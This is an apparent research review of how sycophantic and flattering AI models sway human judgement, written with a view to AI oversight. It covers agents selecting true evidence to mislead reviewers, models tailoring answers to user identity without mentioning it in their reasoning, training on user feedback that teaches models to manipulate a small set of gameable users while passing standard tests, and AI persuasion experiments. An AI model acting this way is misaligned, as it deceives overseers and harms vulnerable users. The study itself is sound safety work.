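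*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled earlier research on ingratiation, or trying to win someone over through compliments, favours or agreement. Ingratiation made people like the ingratiator more, but raised their evaluations of that person's performance only slightly. It worked less well when the motive was easy to see.

The participants in the 1997 experiment knew the praise was empty, but the computer had no obvious motive for giving it. Seeing that a flatterer wants something may therefore protect people more than knowing that the praise is empty. An overseer may not look for a motive behind an AI agent's compliment either.

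Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, found that chief executives with high status in the corporate elite were attractive targets for flattery and agreement from other managers and board members. Over twelve months, colleagues and close subordinates admitted to an average of 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight into strategy, according to Social Science Space. Flattered executives overrated their own abilities and were slower to change course when the company did badly. Roberto (2012), in *Flattery Can Lead You Nowhere*, notes that the researchers found no direct link between flattery and company performance. Flattery affected performance through the executive's self-confidence. Henretty (2012), in *Mirror, mirror*, reports that heavily flattered leaders of underperforming companies were up to 64 per cent more likely to lose their jobs.

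The study did not assign flattery at random, so some executives may have attracted it because they were already overconfident. It is still the study in this research that comes closest to the position of a senior release reviewer, because the executives' status exposed them to more flattery, and the compliments were about judgement in their own field and only slightly untrue.

### What agreeable AI models do to people's judgement

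AI models take the user's side more readily than people do, partly because their training rewards answers that users like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51 per cent of cases.

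Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again.

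In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its affirmation influenced them just as much. An overseer who says she doesn't trust an agent may therefore still give weight to its agreement. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and many participants described models that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair".

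These experiments had no neutral model, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves, rather than from the affirming model making them overconfident.

In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political issues such as gun control. One group in the first experiment talked about cats and dogs instead, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further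 above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than flattery did. An overseer who tells an agent to stop complimenting her may therefore get reports that are less pleasant to read but just as one-sided.

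Compliments may not be the best way to win trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without compliments increased trust, while people's attitudes to the topic, self-driving vehicles, hardly changed.

Results are hard to compare partly because researchers mean different things by sycophancy. As *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) explains, some count agreement with false claims, and others count support for the user's political views or side in a quarrel. A model can also be sycophantic by failing to question how the user has framed a problem. This last kind could matter most in oversight. If a reviewer asks whether a model passed a test, an agent can answer correctly without mentioning that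 the test measures the wrong thing.

### Why agreement can mislead a rational reader

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even a reader who isn't vain and reasons correctly from what she sees. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model fails a safety test only when its instructions are long. She considers it equally likely that length makes no difference, which is in fact the case. She mentions her suspicion to an AI agent and asks for examples of failures. The agent shows her three, all with long instructions.

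If her suspicion were right, every failure would involve long instructions. If it were wrong, suppose that half of them would. Each example is then twice as likely under her hypothesis as under the truth. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio once for each example:

**odds after three examples = 1 × (1 / 0.5)³ = 8 to 1**

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, so her belief in the wrong hypothesis rises from 50 to 89 per cent. All three failures are real, so she could check each of them against the log and find nothing wrong.

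Her mistake is to assume that the agent drew the examples at random from all the failures. If it looked for failures that fitted her suspicion, it would have found three whether she was right or wrong, so they tell her nothing. How far her belief should move depends on how she thinks the agent chose:

| What the reader assumes about the agent | Each fitting example multiplies the odds by | Belief after three examples |
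|---|---|---|
| It always picks at random | 2 | 89% |
| It picks at random half the time and looks for a fit the other half | 1.33 | 70% |
| It always looks for a fit | 1 | 50% |

A moderately suspicious reader is better off than a trusting one, but 70 per cent is still too high if the agent always looks for a fit.

Batista and Griffiths also show that this kind of agreement leaves the average belief of a large group unchanged. In a group of 100 reviewers, for example, half might tell the agent one hypothesis and half the other. If each then sees three equally strong examples that fit their own hypothesis, each ends up 89 per cent sure of it, but the group is still evenly split, so someone who tracked only the average opinion would miss the harm.

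To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were of it, and an AI model gave them another set that obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

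| Sets that the AI showed | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the model chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets discovered the rule five times as often as people who used the model without special instructions. The model hindered discovery even without flattering anyone. When the researchers instructed it to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

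Number sets that contradicted the guess helped less than random ones, possibly because a contradicting set can still fit other wrong rules. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "even numbers in increasing order". If the result carries over to oversight, a reviewer would learn more from a random sample of log entries than from an agent's best counterexample to her theory.

The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had almost nothing at stake. The gain in confidence with the ordinary model was also small. The difference was large because random examples made people much less sure, which was appropriate, since most of them still hadn't found the rule.

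### Knowing that the adviser may be sycophantic

A sensible person who knows about sycophancy would discount what an agreeable agent tells her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test how well such discounting works. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user stated an opinion, a chatbot replied with evidence, and the user updated her belief by Bayes' rule. Some replies were impartial and others supported whatever the user had just said. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false.

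Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and kept estimating how sycophantic it was, went wrong much less often than naive users. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. When the share was higher, they noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the chatbot, so constant sycophancy was less dangerous to them than occasional sycophancy.

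Restricting the chatbot to true statements did not remove the problem, because it could still choose which facts to mention. It misled informed users more often than a chatbot that could make things up, probably because biased selection is harder to detect statistically than invention. An overseer who confirms that every citation in a report is real can therefore still be misled by how the citations were selected.

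Chandra and colleagues' simulated users could learn about the world only from the chatbot, so the results apply to an overseer who reads only the agent's summaries. An overseer who also reads the logs has evidence that the agent didn't select.

### When agreeable advice made choices more moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants read about each problem and said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI model, or after a chat with a model instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

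The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic, as 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between participants who decided alone. If they had taken the advice at face value, they should have moved further apart. The chats also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

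Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in fields such as economics, psychology and computer science, and 82 per cent predicted the reverse, that the advice would make choices diverge. Senior researchers were no more accurate than junior ones. The survey drew respondents' attention to sycophancy before they made their predictions, which may have led them to overestimate its effect.

But with the more sycophantic model, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the participants' leaning, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. Even then, the chats did not push people further apart than deciding alone did.

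Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect advice to be somewhat slanted, allow for that and still learn from it. An adviser that gives 62 arguments for a choice and 38 against it can still raise objections that someone had overlooked. People who used AI at least once a week moderated their choices more than others did. This fits the explanation, though frequent users may differ in other ways. On this account, sycophancy misleads people mainly when there is more of it than they are used to.

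The experiments on quarrels and politics made different comparisons from this one, so the results may not conflict, though they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming model with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic model with no adviser at all. A sycophantic adviser could well be worse than a candid one and still better than none. The difference in comparisons may also explain why people in the quarrel experiments preferred the affirming model, while those in the decision experiment slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two agreeable ones.

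The rule-discovery task also differed in that its participants had no evidence except what the AI showed them, whereas participants in the decision experiment received a full description of the problem before they spoke to the AI. An overseer's position can resemble either, depending on how much she reads before she consults the agent.

Switching to another AI model probably won't solve the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. However, none of these models was trying to bring about a particular decision. Their opposing arguments produced some of the moderating effect, and a manipulative agent would have a reason to omit such arguments.

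### Experts and lay people

None of these AI experiments compares experts with lay people. Cheng and colleagues checked whether demographics, personality and attitudes to AI changed the effect, and concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible. But their participants were judging quarrels, a subject with no obvious specialists. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic models misled people in problem-solving tasks, but all the participants were novices. The chief executives in the corporate study were experienced, but the researchers compared them with one another, not with beginners.

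*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) argues that expertise should protect people. An expert can spot an error that the AI has accepted and use the AI's willingness to agree to improve the work, while a novice may state a misconception and have the AI approve it. This is plausible when the expert is right. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may trust an AI's feedback without noticing that it depends on their own earlier answers. An expert could make the same mistake if she includes her theory in the question, and she is more likely than a novice to have a theory.

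The Bayesian calculation suggests how both could be true. Suppose that 80 out of 100 experts lean towards the right explanation of a test result, compared with 50 out of 100 novices, and that everyone starts out 80 per cent sure of their own view. An agent then gives each person three examples that fit that view, each twice as likely if the view is right as if it is wrong. Each person's odds of being right, as they see them, rise from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. Only 20 experts end up wrong, compared with 50 novices, but those 20 are just as sure as the novices are. An expert could do better if she knew the field well enough to ask for the examples the agent had left out, but she would have little reason to ask if she were already 97 per cent sure.

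## Tests of whether AI models adapt to the person they address

An AI agent can tailor a report to a particular overseer only if it has information about her and that information changes what it writes. Her questions and her reactions to the answers give it some information, and the software may give it more. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads.

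### What models infer about their users

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and researchers can examine these in models whose weights are public. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method compresses what a model has inferred about its user, its user model, into 128 numbers:

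1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 attributes, including education, political orientation, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. The researchers record the probability that the model gives to each answer.
2. They take the model's hidden state at the end of the conversation, a list of 4,096 numbers, and multiply it by a matrix **A**, which reduces it to 128 numbers.
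3. They give a second copy of the model the same questions without the conversation. They multiply the 128 numbers by another matrix, **B**, and add the result to the second copy's hidden state.
4. They adjust **A** and **B**, and nothing else, until the second copy's answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

In symbols, with *h* for a hidden state:

**user vector = A × h(conversation)**

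**new h(question) = h(question) + B × user vector**

The second copy has no access to the conversation, so anything it gets right about that user must come through the 128 numbers. Simple classifiers can predict the attributes from these numbers almost as well as from the full hidden state.

Researchers can also use the numbers to change what the model has inferred. For example, they calculate the average difference in hidden state between users the model classes as low earners and those it classes as middle earners, then add that difference to the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for random edits of the same size. The targeted edits weren't precise, as they also changed answers about the other attributes 37 per cent of the time.

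Changing Llama's inference about the user's intent also changed its behaviour. The model refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but only 62 per cent after Holmov and colleagues shifted the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign. Changing the inferred gender had no more effect than a random edit.

The models represented the difference between adversarial and benign users in almost the same way as the difference between users who were sceptical of AI and users who trusted it. The same was true of the difference between users with low and high tolerance for errors. A model might therefore represent a careful reviewer somewhat like an attacker. But more than half of the texts that the researchers used to train their matrices were adversarial prompts, so the traits may simply have occurred together in that data.

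The 13 attributes don't include professional expertise or self-image. The closest are education and the complexity of the user's reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that small models infer things about their users and act on those inferences, but it didn't test whether the models choose arguments to suit the person.

### Famous names and unspoken adjustments

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models and included real people's names among the users. The study gave Claude 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public. For each user, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. The questions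 were the same for every user, and the answers should not have depended on who was asking.

Claude's answers still shifted slightly. With well-known people in AI, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions about itself than with members of the public, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded more harshly, by 0.11 points out of 10. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller with invented employees of the same organisations.

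Some individuals had larger effects. When the user was presented as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5.0 points less confident in its self-predictions and was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often. When the user was presented as the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was suspicious of them 14 points more often. The most extreme results among 280 people will be partly due to chance. But Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant in 16.

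The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In a sample of about 14,000 trials, Claude did so in 0.84 per cent, though the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning. Older models mentioned the user more often: Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent of its reasoning and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64 per cent. A monitor that searched the newer models' reasoning for signs of tailoring would have missed nearly all of it. The reasoning may not have caused the tailoring, because at least 80 per cent of the average shift in confidence remained when the researchers switched reasoning off.

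Claude became more modest and more critical with well-known people in AI, which does not look like flattery. This change could still mislead a safety researcher who tests a model under her own name, because she may find it slightly less overconfident than other users do. Clear criteria seem to reduce the effect of identity. Three of four detailed marking guides closed the gap in grading, and a pilot task of judging whether a model had gamed its own scoring, which has a fairly objective answer, showed no effect.

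### Do models defer more to experts?

A model that defers more to experts would repeat their mistakes more often than it repeats novices' mistakes. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven small models multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate was similar whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority in the subject, varying by at most 4.4 percentage points within any one model.

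Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a larger test with 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. They presented the same wrong answers to the models in 21 ways, varying the user's expertise, how sure she was or whose opinion the answer was said to be. The models' accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between users who called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts.

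Other wordings had much larger effects. Accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28, when the user presented the wrong answer as what "we" think and asked what "we" think the answer is. Seo and colleagues warn that this wording may change the task, because the model may treat the answer as part of a story it has to continue. If the effect is real, an overseer who writes to an agent as a teammate may get more agreement than one who states her qualifications.

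*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers had seven models answer questions in medicine, economics and business, then suggested a new, wrong answer and asked each model to keep its answer or switch. Models generally switched more often when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists than when no one endorsed it.

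| Whose wrong answer it was | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's, as a beginner, intermediate or advanced | Wang and colleagues | Agreement varied by at most 4.4 points within a model |
| The user's, as an expert, an expert in another field or a non-expert | Seo and colleagues | Accuracy varied by at most 2 points |
| An unnamed expert's, reported by the user | Seo and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 16 points |
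| The user's and the model's together ("we") | Seo and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 29 points |
| A physician's or a panel of economists', reported by the user | Guo and colleagues | Models generally switched more often than after a neutral suggestion |

Guo and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of the user's perceived expertise, but the authorities in it were other people whose opinions the user passed on. That may explain the apparent conflict, since models seem to give weight to an absent expert's opinion but little to a user's account of her own qualifications. However, this doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models followed a wrong answer less often when it was attributed to a third person with the same credentials as the user than when the user gave it as her own.

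Models were also much more likely to switch answers when they were uncertain. Guo and colleagues asked a model each question up to 100 times before challenging it, and treated the model as certain only if it gave the same answer every time. On the economics questions, models switched in 10.1 per cent of cases when they were certain and 37.6 per cent when they were not. Expert reviewers often work on questions that nobody has settled, where an agent is probably less certain of its answer.

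Nearly all of these experiments state the user's expertise in a sentence, so they may underestimate its effect. Holmov and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise users' attributes from such statements. The classifiers scored 0.99 on similar statements, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on Llama's inferences from natural conversations. An hour of expert questions could therefore affect a model differently from a claim to be an expert, but none of the three studies of deference tested this.

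Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states for the three levels of expertise largely overlapped, and concluded that models do not represent expertise. That conclusion seems too strong, at least for newer models. When Zhong and colleagues told Claude that an unknown user's job was to test it for misaligned behaviour, its confidence in its self-predictions fell by 3.8 points, more than the average drop for famous users. Claude also mentioned the user and the possibility of a test far more often in its reasoning. A user's expertise can change how a model describes itself even if it doesn't make the model agree with them more.

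### Deferring to a claim and giving in to a person

A model defers to a claim when it treats the claim as evidence. This is sensible if the source is often right, and Seo and colleagues found that correct suggestions made models more accurate. Flattering a person means telling her what she would like to hear, whatever the evidence. An experiment that only counts changed answers can't easily distinguish deference from flattery.

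*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others had been trained further as assistants. The researchers measured both whether a claim changed the answer and how far it shifted the odds between the right answer and a wrong one.

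Counting changed answers can make a model look immune to a claim that influenced it. Suppose a professor's wrong claim influences two models equally, dividing each one's odds in favour of the right answer by eight. The first model favoured the right answer by 20 to 1 and still favours it by 2.5 to 1, so it keeps its answer. The second started at 5 to 1 and now favours the wrong answer by 1.6 to 1, so it changes its answer.

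Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues tested ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, and the assistants ranked the two claims in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Models therefore seem to learn whose claims to believe from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to please users.

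Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user doubted a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it. Every assistant gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had started with equal confidence. Suggesting a wrong answer had a stronger effect. Of the questions they would otherwise have got right, the assistants adopted the wrong answer on 12 to 52 per cent if the user suggested it before they answered, and on 61 to 100 per cent if the user suggested it afterwards.

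The timing of an overseer's objection may therefore matter more than her title. If she objects to a correct finding, an agent may withdraw it, and she may mistake the withdrawal for confirmation that she was right. The main experiments used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger agents that reason before answering may be less likely to give in. The researchers also did not examine whether a model praises experts differently or selects different evidence for them, which would be closer to tailoring its response to the person.

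### How training on approval can produce targeting

A model can learn to single people out without being designed to, if its training rewards users' approval and some users approve of bad answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users played by another AI model.

In one setting, Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or drug use. Most users gave high ratings to sound advice. A minority, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups and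 repeated the process.

The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users even when they were only 2 per cent of all users, and it continued to advise everyone else properly. A calculation with invented ratings shows why so few are enough. Suppose honest replies score 0.6 with everyone, while manipulative replies score 0.9 with gameable users and 0.1 with the rest. A model that can tell the two groups apart then gets its highest average rating by manipulating only the gameable users, however few they are.

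| How the model behaves | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 1.00 × 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Manipulative only with gameable users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 | 0.606 |

Manipulating everyone would badly lower the average score and would beat honesty only if more than 62.5 per cent of users were gameable. Selective manipulation beats honesty whatever the share of gameable users, though the gain is small, at 0.3*p*, where *p* is that share. A developer who watched only the average score would see it rise by 1 per cent, which could pass for an ordinary improvement.

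Targeting benefits a model only if it can recognise gameable users. The model loses 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1) each time it manipulates a user who is not gameable. Even a model that identifies every gameable user loses its advantage if it also manipulates more than about 1.2 per cent of the others (0.006 / (0.98 × 0.5)). The model has to identify users more accurately when gameable users are rarer.

In the main experiment, the model received notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Because the targets were marked as gullible, not expert, the results do not show that experts are likely targets.

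The model could also learn to target users when the mark did not describe a weakness. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them only by their favourite colour. The model learned to target them faster than when the notes called them gullible, possibly because that word had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others.

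Training of this kind could presumably teach a model to adapt to any trait that predicts approval. If senior reviewers approved bad reports more readily when the reports agreed with their published views, the model could learn to write such reports for senior reviewers. Nobody has run that experiment, which would need simulated experts who check claims in their field but are less strict about conclusions they already favour.

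### Detecting a model that targets few people

The original model and the one that had learned to target 2 per cent of users did not differ on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests did not include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. But when the model booked tickets through a system that always failed, this filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead of lying that the booking had succeeded.

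Flattery of users in general is easier to notice than flattery of a select few. Wang and colleagues recount that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after critics widely condemned it for uncritically mirroring users' sentiments. If the model had singled out only 2 per cent of its users for this treatment, there would have been far fewer complaints, and anyone else who tried to reproduce the problem might have found nothing wrong.

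### Larger models and real feedback

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) found that more capable models can be better at resisting this kind of training, but can also be better at exploiting people. The researchers trained 11 models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from the 2024 study. Half of the users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others, and how that difference varied with model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that larger models always targeted gameable users more, and −1 that they always targeted them less.

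| Setting | What marked a gameable user | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Notes describing the user as insecure and easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| Advice on a risky action | Messages that sought validation | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Messages that showed entrenched opinions | +0.72 |

In the therapy setting, larger models found safe ways to earn high ratings, such as a better tone. They did worse in the other two settings, where they had to infer the user's type from her writing. The researchers traced the reversal partly to these written cues and partly to the model's role, which was therapist in the first setting and general assistant in the others.

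The political setting comes closest to tailoring for an expert, because its users had strong opinions rather than being gullible. An overseer with well-known, firm views resembles them. But those users were designed to reward agreement, whereas a good reviewer with firm views may still mark down a report that panders to them.

The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues chose the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so one unusual manipulative reply could become an example for the model to imitate. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. A model that rarely manipulates may produce no manipulative reply among those five, so the training would have nothing harmful to reward.

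Both studies used simulated users, but developers also train on feedback from real ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The developers combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They noticed that the predicted reactions sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users tend not to give refusals a "Love" reaction. This is a mild case of user approval differing from the quality of a reply, and it doesn't show that the chatbot targeted particular users.

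Paid raters have some protection that users lack. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Raters lose this protection when they talk to the model themselves, because their messages reveal information about them. An evaluator is in much the same position as the simulated users if she works with an agent every day under her own name, its memory is switched on, and her approvals feed back into its training.

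## Persuasion experiments: how much does tailoring add?

An AI agent that has inferred an overseer's beliefs can exploit them only if knowing them makes its messages more convincing. Researchers have tested whether such knowledge helps mostly on political questions, by giving a model information about some participants and withholding it for others. The information has usually made little difference to how persuasive the model was. But AI models can change people's minds considerably without it, so a small effect of tailoring doesn't mean that people are safe from persuasion.

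### The largest test

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They instructed 19 AI models to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

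The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. They added the participant's first rating, and her own explanation of it, to the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations that included these details and nine facts such as age and party. They also trained a reward model on the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the effect, and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain was about a twentieth of that. Other changes added much more:

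| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

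The extra claims were often wrong. Telling a recent version of GPT-4o to use information reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the number of claims probably mattered more than whether they were false.

### Why other experiments seem to disagree

A debate experiment once seemed to show a clear gain from tailoring. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. The study measured whether participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate. Compared with a human opponent who had no facts, GPT-4 with the facts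 raised the odds of this by 81 per cent. GPT-4 without the facts raised them by 22 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4's persuasiveness with the facts and without them. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in odds at 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to +128 per cent. Leaving ties aside, the tailored version would be more persuasive about 60 per cent of the time (1.49 / 2.49), but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 49 and 69 per cent. The experiment therefore leaves open whether tailoring helped.

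*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring in two experiments with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom, which moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points whether or not they drew on the participant's traits and beliefs. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points.

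Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no advantage from tailoring, even when they gave GPT-4 more attributes. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned that stronger models or different methods might do better.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest positive result. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, messages that ChatGPT matched to the reader's psychological profile influenced people more than unmatched ones. The studies covered marketing, health and politics, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), and some measured people's willingness to pay or donate.

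If a model has poor information about a reader, tailoring its message can be worse than not tailoring it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both studies, and correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one.

A simple model helps to explain the mixed results. Suppose that a message has room for one of two arguments, and that the better one for a given reader moves her *d* points further than the other. A model that picks the better argument with probability *q*, instead of choosing at random, gains:

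**gain from tailoring = (q − 0.5) × d**

With invented figures and *d* = 4 points, the gain depends heavily on what the model knows:

| What the model knows about the reader | Chance of picking the better argument | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 |
| Her age, party and education | 55% | 0.2 points |
| Which arguments she has accepted before | 90% | 1.6 points |

The topic affects *d*. If the same argument works best on nearly everyone, even perfect knowledge of the reader adds almost nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that this may be true of many political issues.

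The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the message used for comparison. A long generic message can include both arguments, which leaves tailoring little to add. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than in the longer British conversations. Even without a profile, a model can respond to what a person says in conversation. The "untailored" conversations in the British experiments were therefore tailored to some extent, and the 0.43 points measure only the effect of the additional information.

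### Persuasion by volume

Even without a profile, AI models can persuade better than people who do it for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and several groups of people argued for the same British policies in text chats. The researchers instructed the models to provide information and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

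| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

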